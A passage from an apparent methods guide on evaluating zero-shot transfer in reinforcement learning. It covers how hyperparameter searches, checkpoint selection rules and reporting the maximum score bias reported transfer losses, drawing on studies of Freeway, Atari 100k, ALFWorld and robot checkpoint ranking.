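On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ordinary training by 9.9 points when model selection uses the test domain, but by only 0.5 points when it uses the training domains. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, summarise this result by saying that most of the gains vanish when the test domain is not used for selection. This is true of IRM and VREx, but ARM keeps 4.7 points of its 5.4-point lead.

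A likely reason is that colour helps to classify images in some sets of training domains but is misleading in the test domain. Networks that use colour then do better on held-back training images, so the settings that would make IRM ignore colour look bad. The same problem arises with a Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle, because it does well in the normal game.

Validating on a left-out domain does not always lead to better hyperparameters. On Colored MNIST, ERM did 14.8 points worse with this method than with selection on the training domains. The dataset has only three domains, so leaving out one for testing and one for validation leaves just one for training. On the other six datasets, the average difference was 1.5 points. A validation domain is useful only if settings that do well on it also tend to do well on the target.

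Zhang and colleagues tried to ensure this by choosing a validation domain between the training domains and the target. In one experiment with hospital data, they added a copy of the correct label that was wrong with a fixed probability in each domain. The probability was 0.9 in the test domain and 0.5 in the validation domain, and it averaged 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 across the training domains. An experimenter could build a similar series of game variants only if they knew roughly how the target differs from the source. A report should state what the experimenter knew, since a user facing an unknown change would not have that information.

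### A regularisation study with a search on Freeway

Farebrother and colleagues tested whether regularisation helps DQN to transfer, using two common methods. Dropout switches off random units of the network during training, so that it cannot rely on just a few of them. Weight decay, or ℓ₂ regularisation, adds a penalty for large weights θ to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_DQN + λ‖θ‖²

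Farebrother and colleagues tried five pairs of dropout rates, five values of the penalty strength λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², and all 25 combinations of the two. They ran each setting five times, for a total of 175 runs, all on the default version of Freeway. They chose dropout rates of 5% in the convolutional layers and 10% in the next layer, with λ = 10⁻⁴, and used these values for all four games.

According to the main text, this combination gave a good balance between training and evaluation performance. The appendix shows that the researchers tested every setting on two of the target versions, dense fast traffic and varying speeds, and looked from the start for a balance between the training score and the zero-shot score. They chose the combination in early testing, and the full search seemed to confirm it. Two of the three Freeway targets were therefore validation variants. The third is not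 an independent test either, because it has the same dense traffic with a harsher penalty for collisions.

The table compares target scores with and without regularisation. The last column divides the change in score by its standard error, an estimate of how much that change would vary by chance between repetitions of the experiment. The standard errors are calculated from the published standard deviations over five runs.

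| Target version | Without | With | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, dense fast traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | +3.6 |
| Freeway, dense fast traffic, higher difficulty | 0.1 | 4.4 | +4.2 |
| Freeway, varying speeds | 15.8 | 20.6 | +8.8 |
| HERO, mode 1 | 82 | 117 | +0.7 |
| HERO, mode 2 | 34 | 30 | −0.2 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | −2.0 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | +1.8 |
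| Space Invaders, moving shields, wider ship | 140 | 146 | +0.1 |
| Space Invaders, mode 9 | 179 | 290 | +0.9 |

All three scores rose clearly in Freeway. In the other games, four scores rose and two fell, and none of the gains reached two standard errors. The score in Space Invaders with moving shields rose by 197 points, but the regularised agents' scores had a standard deviation of 221. These six results are the fairer test, because Farebrother and colleagues had fixed the regularisation strength using another game. With five runs each, the results neither establish nor rule out a general benefit.

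In both dense-traffic versions of Freeway, the regularised agents scored only slightly more than an agent that repeats the best single action. Regularisation may have improved their scores simply by making the policy more likely to keep moving up the screen. This would not explain the result in the version with varying speeds, where the regularised agents scored nearly three times as much as the best single action.

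Regularisation lowered the source score in every game. In Breakout it fell from 72.5 to 34.1, which cut the transfer loss from 29.1 points to 3.1 even though the agents did worse on both versions. Choosing settings by the smallest loss would have selected the worse agents. The written plan therefore has to state which score will be used to choose settings and which games it will be measured on.

A rule that used only the source score would have rejected regularisation in Freeway, because regularisation lowered the score on the default game by 5.5 points. Source-only selection has the real weakness that it can never accept a lower source score for better transfer. *Finding Lost Domain Generalization* (2022) makes a related argument about image classifiers, suggesting that domain-generalisation methods affect performance through the balance they strike between fitting the training data and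 keeping the model simple, and that the selection strategy matters at least as much as the way complexity is controlled. With validation variants, an experimenter can make this trade-off without looking at the target. The Freeway search would have been a sound use of them if the results had treated Freeway as a validation game and only the other three games as tests.

### Separate searches for every version

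Rusu and colleagues ran a separate grid search for each of their 72 game versions. The grid had four learning rates and two values each for batch size, update frequency and target network refresh rate. The target network is a slowly changing copy of the agent's network that DQN-type algorithms learn from. They ran each of the 32 settings with two random seeds, for 64 runs per version and 4,608 in total. For each version, they reported the average of the three best agents.

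Nobody had published Rainbow-IQN results for these versions. With one setting for all of them, a low score could have meant that the version was hard or that the learning rate did not suit it. Rusu and colleagues accepted a risk of maximisation bias because they considered wrong conclusions about the games a greater risk. Maximisation bias arises because the best of many noisy results is partly lucky, so it tends to overstate what the same setting would achieve again. They reported the top three agents instead of studying each setting with more seeds, citing limited computing resources.

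The zero-shot policies were not tuned on the target, because they came from the search on the default game. The search on each target produced only the target-trained reference. Tuning the reference is appropriate because a poor learning rate would lower its score and make the zero-shot policy look better by comparison. Taking the top three of 64 runs probably inflates the reference score, which makes the zero-shot policy look worse. It probably inflates the source score too, but the zero-shot score on the target was not used to select runs.

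### Equal budgets and fresh seeds

A comparison between two methods also depends on how much tuning each received. Farebrother and colleagues chose the regularised agent from 35 settings but used a single setting from earlier work for the unregularised agent, which favours regularisation. However, they kept a learning rate and training length that suited ordinary DQN, even though dropout usually slows learning. The training length put the regularised agents at a disadvantage on default Breakout. Doubling it to 100 million frames raised their score from 34.1 to 66.4, but raised the unregularised agents' score only from 72.5 to 73.4.

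Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every algorithm 20 trials and tuned shared settings, such as the learning rate, separately for each. They repeated the study three times with newly drawn settings, so their error bars include variation from the hyperparameter search. With selection on the training domains, the best of the 13 other algorithms averaged only 0.9 points more than ERM across the seven datasets, a difference that was not statistically significant. Giving every method the same number of trials can still disadvantage one with more hyperparameters, because the trials cover less of its range. In this study, however, more trials brought no significant improvement.

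The tuning budget should also count the agent's interaction with the environment. Hakhverdyan (2024) points out in *Accounting for Hyperparameter Tuning in Online Reinforcement Learning* that most studies leave out the interaction they use for tuning. In Rusu and colleagues' study, the search for one game version took 12.8 billion steps, 64 times as many as training a single agent. A report can give the number of settings, the seeds per setting and the length of each run so that readers can work out the total.

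After the search, the experimenter should discard its agents and train new ones with the winning setting and new random seeds. Otherwise, if the setting won because its two runs were lucky, the published result will include those lucky scores. With the Space Invaders versions divided as in the previous section, one could run each of 32 settings twice, choose the setting with the highest average score on the ten validation variants, train ten new agents with it on the default game, and test them once on the 21 targets. The ten new runs add about 16% to the 64 already used in the search.

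### Do settings carry over between games?

The main objection to fixing settings in advance is that one value may suit some games and handicap a method in others. Research on lifelong reinforcement learning, in which an agent goes on learning for as long as it runs, gives this some support. *Position* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2025) criticises the practice in Atari of testing each setting for 200 million frames and then reporting results over the same length of training. An earlier version of this work, *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024), proposes that if an agent will run for n steps, the experimenter may train it with each setting for only k per cent of them, or ⌊0.01kn⌋ steps. The agent then runs for all n steps with the best setting and no further tuning.

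Mesbahi and colleagues applied this to DQN in a simple game of catching falling objects, where two entries in the agent's input swap places every 10,000 steps. The full run lasted 10 million steps, and tuning at k = 1 used 100,000. Agents tuned this way learned fast at first, but their performance then collapsed. The short tuning runs had selected a learning rate of 10⁻³, while tuning over the full run selected 10⁻⁴. The same collapse occurred when the task was to balance a pole on a cart, although nothing about that task changes over time. The length of the tuning runs can therefore matter as much as a change of game, and shortening them to save computing time may lead an experimenter to choose too high a learning rate.

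In another experiment, Mesbahi and colleagues tuned SAC, an algorithm for continuous movements, on a simulated four-legged robot that was learning to walk. Halfway through the full training period, the task changed from walking to running. The tuned agent learned to walk faster than one with standard settings, but then learned almost nothing about running. This suggests that settings tuned on one task may work badly on the next, but it is not a clean test, because the tuning was very short and the largest memory of past experience they tried held 10,000 steps, compared with a million in the standard settings. The agent also kept learning after the change, so the experiment does not measure zero-shot transfer.

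Cha and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tested the same issue with image classifiers that learn new classes over time. They tuned each algorithm on one dataset and then applied the chosen settings to a different dataset with the same number of tasks. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading algorithms failed to match their published performance. Cha and Cho conclude that the usual protocol had greatly overestimated these algorithms. Even if each dataset needs its own settings, a user who has to act on new data without tuning would get the lower performance.

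Different games may need different hyperparameters, but an experimenter can allow for much of this without using the target game. Each source game can have its own settings, chosen on that game's validation variants, so Pong and Space Invaders need not share a learning rate. If a method's supporters think it also needs tuning for each target, they can publish a second result next to the first, clearly labelled as target-selected. The difference between the two results shows how much the method depends on information that a zero-shot user would lack. This difference was 15.7 points for IRM on Colored MNIST, compared with 6.3 for ordinary training.

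## Choosing a checkpoint from the training history

One training run produces many policies, even with every hyperparameter fixed. Saving a copy every 500,000 frames during a 50-million-frame run gives 100 checkpoints, whose scores on the source and target games can differ widely. Readers therefore need to know the selection rule, the procedure used to choose which checkpoint to test and report, to interpret a transfer loss.

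### Six selection rules

| Rule | Procedure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | Train for the planned number of frames and test the final policy | How well does a policy transfer if the user stops training on schedule? |
| Mean of the last k | Test each of the final k checkpoints on source and target, then average the scores | How well does a typical policy from late in training transfer? |
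| Best on training episodes | Average the scores of the most recent games in the training log, and keep the checkpoint with the highest average | How well does a policy transfer if the user relies on the log? |
| Best on separate source episodes | At intervals, freeze the weights, play extra games on the source, and keep the checkpoint with the highest average | How well does a policy transfer if the user pays for extra play on the source game? |
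| Best on a validation variant | Do the same on a changed version of the game that serves only for selection | How well does a policy transfer if the user prepares for changes without knowing the target? |
| Best on the target | Play every checkpoint on the target and keep the best | How well could this run have done if someone had known which checkpoint to take? |

Averaging the scores of the last k checkpoints gives the expected score of one picked from them at random, but it doesn't select a single policy to use. The experimenter has to fix k in advance, since a different k can give a different loss.

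Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the target game uses information that a zero-shot test does not allow. The resulting score is useful as an upper bound, and reports should label it "target-selected, upper bound" wherever it appears. The bound covers only the saved checkpoints of that run, and another run of the same algorithm might do better.

The scores below, from an invented run with five checkpoints, show how much the selection rule can matter. Scores on training episodes are a little lower than on separate episodes because the agent takes more random actions while it is learning.

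| Frames | Training episodes | Separate source episodes | Validation variant | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 12 | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 million | 20 | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| 30 million | 25 | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| 40 million | 28 | 32 | 7 | 3 |
| 50 million | 29 | 30 | 5 | 2 |

The six rules turn these scores into the following results, with source scores taken from the separate episodes.

| Rule | Checkpoint | Source score | Target score | Loss |
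|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 50 million | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| Mean of the last three | 30 to 50 million | 30.3 | 3.7 | 26.7 |
| Best on training episodes | 50 million | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| Best on separate source episodes | 40 million | 32 | 3 | 29 |
| Best on the validation variant | 20 million | 23 | 9 | 14 |
| Best on the target (upper bound) | 10 million | 14 | 10 | 4 |

The loss ranges from 4 to 29 points, although the training was the same in every case. The checkpoint selected on the target game has by far the smallest loss, but mostly because it plays the source game badly. Its target score is only one point higher than that of the checkpoint selected on the validation variant.

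Both scores in a loss must come from the same checkpoint. Subtracting the best target score in the run (10) from the best source score (32) gives 22 points, which is not the loss of any policy.

### How the rules compare on a single task

Many experimenters never choose a rule, because their software has a default. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed several widely used code libraries and found three rules. Stable-Baselines3 returns the last policy unless the user chooses another rule. Sample Factory and RL Games keep the policy that did best in recent training episodes. Stable-Baselines3 can also choose a policy by testing on separate episodes, by default five every 10,000 steps.

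The study then compared the three rules on tasks that use the same environment for training and testing. The comparison therefore shows how well each rule finds a good policy for one task, but it does not measure transfer. It is still relevant to a transfer loss, because the source score is one of that loss's two terms.

#### Measures of degradation and selection

Performance during reinforcement learning often falls after it has risen, partly because each policy generates the data for its own next update. To measure this, let f(π) be the average return of policy π, π_t the latest policy, π* the best policy so far, and m the average return of all policies so far. Echevarrieta and colleagues define degradation as

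δ = (f(π*) − f(π_t)) / (f(π*) − min{f(π_t), m})

Degradation is 0 if the latest policy is the best so far, and 1 if it has fallen to the run's average or below.

Selection accuracy measures how much of the achievable return a rule recovers. With π̃ for the policy that the rule picks and f_min for the lowest return so far, it is

α = (f(π̃) − f_min) / (f(π*) − f_min)

Suppose the best policy so far has a return of 1,000, the latest 700 and the worst 100, and the average is 400. Degradation is then 300/600, or 0.5. A rule that picks a policy with a return of 900 has an accuracy of 800/900, or 0.89. When policies are selected on separate episodes, Echevarrieta and colleagues use a stricter comparison, in which π* is the best policy the run would have reached if the time for those extra episodes had gone into more training.

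A third measure, selection efficiency, is the share of training that the run needed to first reach the selected policy's return. If the run above first reached 900 at iteration 60 of 100, its efficiency is 0.6, and the last 40 iterations did not raise the reported return.

#### Results

Echevarrieta and colleagues trained PPO with 30 different seeds on each of seven control tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking over terrain with a two-legged robot, and moving five other simulated bodies. To estimate each policy's true return, they played 500 episodes from a fixed set of starting states, separate from those used for selection. The rule based on training episodes averaged the returns of the latest 50. For selection on separate episodes, they played five episodes per policy and tested policies as often as they could while using about 20% as many resources as the learning.

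Median degradation ranged from 0.02 for the spacecraft to 0.44 for Walker2d, a simulated walker. The table shows how often one rule picked a better policy than another at the same point of a run, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Low degradation (below 0.25) | Middle | High (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate episodes beat last policy | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Separate episodes beat training episodes | 75% | 88% | 92% |
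| Training episodes beat last policy | 44% | 61% | 80% |

The 100% in the first row is unsurprising, because high degradation means by definition that the last policy is far below the best one, so almost any sensible rule will find a better one. The 66% at low degradation is more informative, but the rate differed between stages of training. Separate episodes beat the last policy in 55% of low-degradation cases early in training and in 81% once performance had levelled off, which is when most experimenters stop.

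These percentages also do not show how large the improvement was. Echevarrieta and colleagues split each run into three stages, which gives 21 combinations of task and stage. The last policy had a median accuracy of at least 0.75 in 20 of them, and the policy chosen using separate episodes did in all 21. Taking the last policy was therefore rarely disastrous. However, an accuracy of zero corresponds to the worst policy of the run, which is often an untrained one, so an accuracy of 0.75 can mean losing a quarter of the agent's improvement during training.

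The difference in efficiency was larger. Median efficiency reached 0.75 in 19 combinations when the checkpoint was chosen using separate episodes, in 12 when it was chosen using training episodes, and in 6 when the last policy was used. Part of the difference came from training for too long. In Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, performance levelled off after about a third of the run on average.

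The comparison also slightly favours separate episodes because Echevarrieta and colleagues tried 24 settings for them but only six for training episodes, and chose each rule's settings by its accuracy on the same runs they then analysed. The advantage is probably small, since accuracy changed little between the best settings.

#### Why training episodes are a poor guide

Using the training log requires no extra computation, but the latest 50 episodes come from several successive policies, so their average doesn't exactly measure the performance of any one of them. The episodes also include the agent's random exploratory actions. In the runs that Echevarrieta and colleagues plotted, the average over training episodes rose smoothly while the true return rose and fell, and it showed drops late or only faintly. This also explains why the rule so often picked a policy much like the last one.

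Separate episodes avoid these problems, and a rough ranking needs only a few. Echevarrieta and colleagues ranked all the policies of a run by 500 episodes and again by a smaller, independent set. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both rankings are identical, averaged between 0.84 and 0.98 with five episodes, depending on the task, and was at least 0.95 on every task with 50. Five episodes did better than larger numbers in this study because, on a fixed budget, playing more episodes per policy means testing fewer policies, and the experimenter may miss a short peak.

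Testing every checkpoint from the same starting states makes the ranking more reliable, because no checkpoint gets an easier set. Stable-Baselines3 draws new starting states for each test by default. In an Atari game, an experimenter can get a similar benefit by reusing one list of episode seeds for all checkpoints.

### When the best source checkpoint is the wrong one

A rule that reliably finds the best policy for the source game may pick a bad one for the target. Farebrother and colleagues saved their DQN agents every 500,000 frames while training them on default Freeway, and tested each checkpoint for 100 episodes on the changed versions. In both versions with dense traffic, the target score rose at first and then fell with further training. They interpret this as overfitting, with the agent first learning to play Freeway and then adjusting to the default traffic.

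The source score, by contrast, rose with training, averaging 3.0 after 10 million frames, 31.4 after 50 million and 32.1 after 100 million. Picking the checkpoint with the highest source score therefore favours late checkpoints, which score almost nothing in dense traffic.

The scores for repeating the up action suggest how this could happen. That policy earns 23.0 points in default Freeway and four or five in dense traffic, so an agent that has learned little more than to keep moving up should also score a few points in dense traffic. To get from 23 to 31 points in the default game, the agent has to learn when to wait for a gap between cars, and what it learns about default traffic may make it wait at the wrong moments elsewhere. Farebrother and colleagues did not test this explanation, but an experimenter could by recording how often each checkpoint moves up.

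In the version with varying speeds, the target score levelled off instead of falling. The best time to stop therefore depends on both the target and the source game. Either dense-traffic version would have been a good validation variant for the other, because their curves have similar shapes. The version with varying speeds would have been a poor validation variant for both, since its flat curve gives no reason to prefer an early checkpoint.

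The evidence for a rise and fall comes only from Freeway. Farebrother and colleagues saw no such clear curve in HERO, Breakout or Space Invaders, and suggest that those games are more complex. The Freeway curves are averages over five runs, smoothed over two neighbouring checkpoints and drawn without error bars. Averaging can hide differences in when each run peaks, and smoothing can flatten a brief peak. These curves are not enough to show that early stopping helps transfer in general.

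The choice of checkpoint also affects the comparison between ordinary and regularised agents. With dropout and weight decay, target scores in Freeway kept rising through most of training, so at 50 million frames the regularised agents were close to their best, while the ordinary agents were past theirs. Farebrother and colleagues reported the final checkpoint for both rather than selecting a favourable one. But the gain from regularisation in dense traffic applies to that training length, and it could have been smaller at an earlier checkpoint.

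### Validation loss and success on unseen tasks

Playing test episodes takes time, so some experimenters instead choose a checkpoint by its validation loss, which is its error in predicting the actions in recordings it has not trained on. They can do this only if there are recordings to imitate, as there are for many robots and language-model agents.

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, found validation loss to be a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint in ALFWorld, a text-based environment with household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. They used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to fine-tune language models on recordings of a scripted expert. They trained the models on three types of task and tested them on three others.

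One model was trained for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data), with a checkpoint tested every five. Its success rate often kept rising after the validation loss had passed its minimum. This happened on both new examples of familiar tasks and unseen task types, and in several settings the best results on unseen types came near the end of training. The same pattern appeared in ScienceWorld, a set of school-science tasks. One possible reason is that the agent always takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability. Its loss can grow because it becomes overconfident in its mistakes, even as its first choice is right more often.

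Stopping training early can help or harm transfer. It would have helped with the dense traffic in Freeway, where further training improved the source score but harmed transfer. On ALFWorld's household tasks, stopping early would have been a mistake, because further training helped transfer even though the validation loss got worse.

For their main comparisons, Ferraz and colleagues stopped selecting checkpoints by validation loss and instead trained for a fixed 10 epochs on ALFWorld and 30 on ScienceWorld. This rule is clear and was the same for every method. But they chose these lengths after seeing how success on the unseen task types changed during training, so the choice used some information from the target tasks. They could have avoided this by choosing the lengths on a fourth type of task, kept out of both training and the final test.

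### Choosing by the worst episode

An experimenter who plays test episodes can compare checkpoints by their lowest score instead of their average. Echevarrieta and colleagues describe how TD7, an algorithm Fujimoto and colleagues published in 2023, uses this rule to save time. TD7 can stop testing a new policy as soon as the policy scores below the current checkpoint's minimum in one episode, because later episodes cannot raise the new policy's minimum.

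Suppose the current checkpoint scored 9, 12, 14, 10 and 13 in five episodes, so its minimum is 9. A new policy scores 18, 15 and then 7. Because 7 is below 9, the test ends after three episodes and the old checkpoint stays, although the new policy averaged 13.3 and the old one 11.6. This rule makes sense for a user who cares most about avoiding bad episodes, but a study that reports average scores would be selecting by one measure and reporting another.

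The minimum also depends on the number of episodes, since more episodes give more chances of a bad one, so all checkpoints must be assigned the same number. In games with a lowest possible score, the rule can stop working. For example, an agent that averages 0.2 points in dense Freeway traffic scores zero in most episodes, so its minimum is zero, and nearly every other checkpoint has the same minimum. Echevarrieta and colleagues mention the rule as a way to reduce the computation needed for selection but did not test it, so their percentages do not apply to it.

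### Choosing without test play

Running even a few trials per checkpoint on a physical robot can take days. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) proposes a way to rank checkpoints from a fixed set of recorded successes, without running them. The paper argues that ordinary prediction error is flawed because it penalises small deviations that the robot could easily correct, and because it keeps counting predictions after a mistake that would already have ended the attempt.

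Their method first works out how much deviation to tolerate. For each moment in a recording, it finds similar moments in the other recordings and measures how much the recorded actions differ from one another. A chosen quantile of these differences becomes the threshold η, which is small when all the recordings agree, such as when the robot is placing a lid, and large when it is moving through free space. If the policy's predicted action deviates from the recorded one by δ, its score at that moment is

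w = 1 if δ ≤ η, and w = exp(−(δ/η − 1)) otherwise

The method computes such a score for each part of the movement, such as shifting and turning the hand. It then combines them into one number p_t between 0 and 1, in which the worst part counts most. Next it multiplies the scores up to each moment:

C_t = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t

The checkpoint's final score is the average of C_t over all moments and recordings. Suppose a checkpoint scores 1 at nine of ten moments and 0.5 at the other, where it makes a mistake. If the mistake comes at the third moment, C_t is 1 twice and 0.5 eight times, for an average of 0.6. If it comes at the ninth, the average is 0.9. A plain average of the ten scores would be 0.95 in both cases.

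#### Results with robots

Kim and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots. They trained ten policies per task by imitation, saved 12 checkpoints of each, and measured the true success rate of every checkpoint in 200 trials. The table gives the rank correlation between each criterion and the true success rate for three kinds of recording. The off-manifold norm measures how far a predicted action lies outside the range of expert actions in similar situations.

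| Criterion | Expert demonstrations | Successes of a trained policy | Same, with random noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Off-manifold norm | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | −0.10 | −0.47 |
| Mean squared error | −0.22 | −0.06 | 0.30 |

RACE's advantage over validation loss is clear with two of the three kinds of recording. It is uncertain with the third, expert demonstrations, because the 95% interval for validation loss (0.01 to 0.93) contains the whole interval for RACE (0.72 to 0.92). RACE ranked the best checkpoint first in 44% of runs and in its top three in 75%, compared with 8% and 25% for picking at random from 12 checkpoints. RACE is therefore better for drawing up a short list than for making the final choice.

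A further test supports the argument about consequential mistakes. Kim and colleagues disturbed one policy slightly all the time, and then strongly but only at critical moments, such as aligning the lid of a box. The mean squared error changed by about 2.5% in both cases. The slight disturbance lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and the RACE score by 1.4%, while the strong one lowered them by 40 percentage points and 52.7%.

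They also ran 1,800 trials with real robots, using two kinds of policy on three tasks each. RACE ranked the checkpoints better than the other criteria. For one kind of policy, validation loss ranked them in nearly the reverse of their true order.

The method has its own settings, including the quantile and the number of similar moments to look up. Choosing them separately for each simulated task gave an average correlation of 0.80, while using the same settings for all tasks gave 0.69. If an experimenter tunes them against measured success, checkpoint selection again depends on test play.

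#### Use in transfer tests between games

Kim and colleagues changed the source of the recordings but not the task, so their results do not show whether RACE can choose a checkpoint for a changed task. All their policies also learned by imitation. A reinforcement-learning agent may win by playing quite differently from the recordings, and would then score low despite playing well. Atari actions are discrete joystick positions, so someone would also have to define a suitable distance between them.

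A more basic limit is which game the recordings come from. In recordings of normal Pong, an agent that follows the opponent's paddle could predict the actions about as well as one that follows the ball, so no method of scoring the predictions would reliably tell the two agents apart. Recordings of the target game, where the opponent stays still, could tell them apart, but someone must first have played that game successfully, and the checkpoint would then be selected using the target. Recordings from a validation variant would be legitimate, but in a simulated game it is usually easier to let the checkpoints play the variant.

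### What to publish

The experimenter should write down the selection rule before any checkpoint plays the target game, in enough detail for someone else to pick the same checkpoint from the same files. This includes which game and episodes the rule uses, how many episodes each checkpoint plays, whether their seeds are fixed, and what happens in a tie. "Default settings of the library" is too vague because different libraries have different defaults. Experimenters who test pretrained agents from a public repository, as Blüml and colleagues did for most of their agents, should give the repository's rule or state that they do not know it.

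In a transfer study, the best way to choose a checkpoint is by its average score on validation variants, if suitable ones exist, for the same reason as with hyperparameters. Otherwise, the last checkpoint is a sound choice for the main result. Selecting by score on separate source episodes is also legitimate and usually yields a better source policy, but the Freeway curves give no reason to expect a better target score. It may even increase the reported transfer loss by raising the source score but not the target score.

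The report should also give the interval between checkpoints and their total number. If checkpoints are far apart, a brief peak in performance can fall between them. If they are close together, there are more scores to choose from, so a rule that picks the highest is more likely to pick one that was high by chance. Any extra episodes used to select a checkpoint should count toward the training budget, as episodes used for tuning do.

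Plotting source and target scores for all checkpoints lets readers see what result any other selection rule would have produced. The test is still zero-shot as long as the experimenter records the choice of checkpoint before plotting the target curve and does not revise it. The curves should show individual runs, without smoothing, or at least the spread between runs. They can require a lot of computation. With 100 checkpoints, 100 episodes per checkpoint and five runs, as in the study by Farebrother and colleagues, each target version takes 50,000 episodes. An experimenter with less computing power can run fewer episodes per checkpoint for the curve and use the full number only for the checkpoint in the main result.

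Papers should report the source and target scores of the last checkpoint alongside those of any selected checkpoint. Using the last checkpoint requires no choice beyond the training length, so readers can compare its results across studies that use different selection rules. If the selected checkpoint transfers much better than the last one, readers also learn that the result depends on a good selection method.

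A target-trained reference needs the same information, because its score also changes during training. In mode 1 of HERO, DQN agents trained on the target itself averaged 1,425 points after 50 million frames and 5,027 after 100 million. In Breakout with hidden bricks, the average fell from 67.6 to 55.2 over the same period, but the standard deviations were more than 30 points, so the drop may be due to chance. Anyone who compares a zero-shot policy with such a reference should choose both checkpoints by a stated rule.

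## How taking the best score biases the reported loss

When an experimenter tests 20 checkpoints and reports the highest score, the result is biased upwards because that score is partly luck. The same maximisation bias inflates the results of hyperparameter searches. In a transfer study, it can make the loss look larger or smaller, depending on which game the highest score came from.

### The size of the bias

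Suppose all N checkpoints of a run have the same true mean score μ. Each test plays n episodes, whose scores have a standard deviation of σ, so the average has a standard error of s = σ/√n. The measured score of checkpoint i is then

X_i = μ + s·Z_i

where Z_i is approximately a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since μ and s are the same for every checkpoint, the highest score belongs to the checkpoint with the highest Z. If the tests are independent, its expected value is

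E[max X_i] = μ + s·e_N

where e_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. It is 1.16 for N = 5, 1.54 for N = 10, 1.87 for N = 20 and 2.51 for N = 100. The bias is s·e_N. For episodes with a standard deviation of 30 points, it comes to:

| Checkpoints tested | 10 episodes each | 100 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 17.7 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 23.8 | 7.5 |

Testing ten times as many checkpoints raises the bias by about 60%, while playing ten times as many episodes cuts it by about two thirds.

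The bias is smaller when some checkpoints really are better than others, because the ranking then depends partly on quality. If the true means are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the winner's score exceeds its true mean by s²·e_N/√(s² + τ²) on average. With 20 checkpoints, ten episodes each and τ equal to s, the bias is 12.5 points instead of 17.7. Using the same list of episode seeds for all checkpoints also reduces the bias. A reader who knows N, n and σ can therefore treat s·e_N as an upper bound on the average bias from selecting among noisy scores.

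### Which way the loss moves

Take 20 checkpoints that all have a true mean of 100 on the source game and 60 on the target, so the true loss is 40%. Episodes have a standard deviation of 30 in both games, and each test plays ten of them, which gives s = 9.5. The expected results are:

| How the experimenter picks and scores the checkpoint | Source | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 100 | 60 | 40% |
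| Best on source, same scores reported | 117.7 | 60 | 49% |
| Best on target, same scores reported | 100 | 77.7 | 22% |
| Best on either, then fresh episodes in both games | 100 | 60 | 40% |

The checkpoint with the best source score was lucky in its source episodes, and that luck does not carry over to the target. Subtracting its ordinary target score from its lucky source score overstates the loss. Selecting the checkpoint with the best target score instead understates the loss, nearly halving it. Two groups could test the same 20 policies and report losses of 49% and 22% because one selected on the source and the other on the target.

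A zero-shot test allows checkpoints to be selected by their scores on the source game, so an experimenter who follows the rules can still bias the reported loss by reusing the selection score as the result. Playing new episodes with the chosen checkpoint and reporting only their scores removes this bias, because luck in the new episodes is independent of the luck that affected the selection.

If a checkpoint is selected on the target game, its result is not zero-shot, even when it is scored again on fresh episodes. In this example the checkpoints are equally good, so it makes no difference which one the experimenter takes. In a real run, some checkpoints suit the target better than others, and selecting on the target favors them. The score on fresh episodes is then accurate, but for a policy that a zero-shot user could not have known to choose.

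Taking the best score inflates a result less when scores are close to their upper limit, because they vary less there. A success rate p measured over n episodes has standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 episodes, that is 5 percentage points at a success rate of 50% but only 1 point at 99%. If an agent nearly always succeeds on the source and succeeds half the time on the target, taking the best score in each game inflates the target score far more and makes the loss look smaller. The source score is also barely inflated if the source is Pong and the agent usually wins 21 to 0, the maximum score.

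### A baseline scored the same way

The best-known case comes from ordinary benchmarking, where agents train and test on the same game. Atari 100k allows an agent 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, in each of 26 games. Two algorithms, CURL and SUNRISE, had better reported results on it than DER, a variant of Rainbow. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that the three sets of scores measured different things. CURL's scores were the highest of ten evaluations during training, while SUNRISE's were the highest of eight hyperparameter configurations, chosen separately for each game, with three runs per configuration.

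Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in both of these ways. When they took the best of ten evaluations, DER scored far above the published results for CURL. To imitate SUNRISE's procedure, they gave DER a dummy hyperparameter, a setting with no effect, and took the score at its best "value" in each game. Any gain from tuning it must be luck, and this gain accounted for much of SUNRISE's reported improvement over DER.

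They also trained 100 runs each of DER and CURL and scored both without taking a maximum. The results strongly favoured DER, reversing the published order. DER's lead may be partly due to a changed setting, because the new runs used a 10-step return instead of the original 20. The effect of taking the maximum does not depend on that change, because it appears when the same version of DER is scored with and without the maximum.

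Averaging over 26 games does not remove this bias. Ordinary noise raises some games' scores and lowers others, so much of it cancels, but taking the maximum in each game pushes every score upwards, so the average keeps the full effect.

### Noise and real decline

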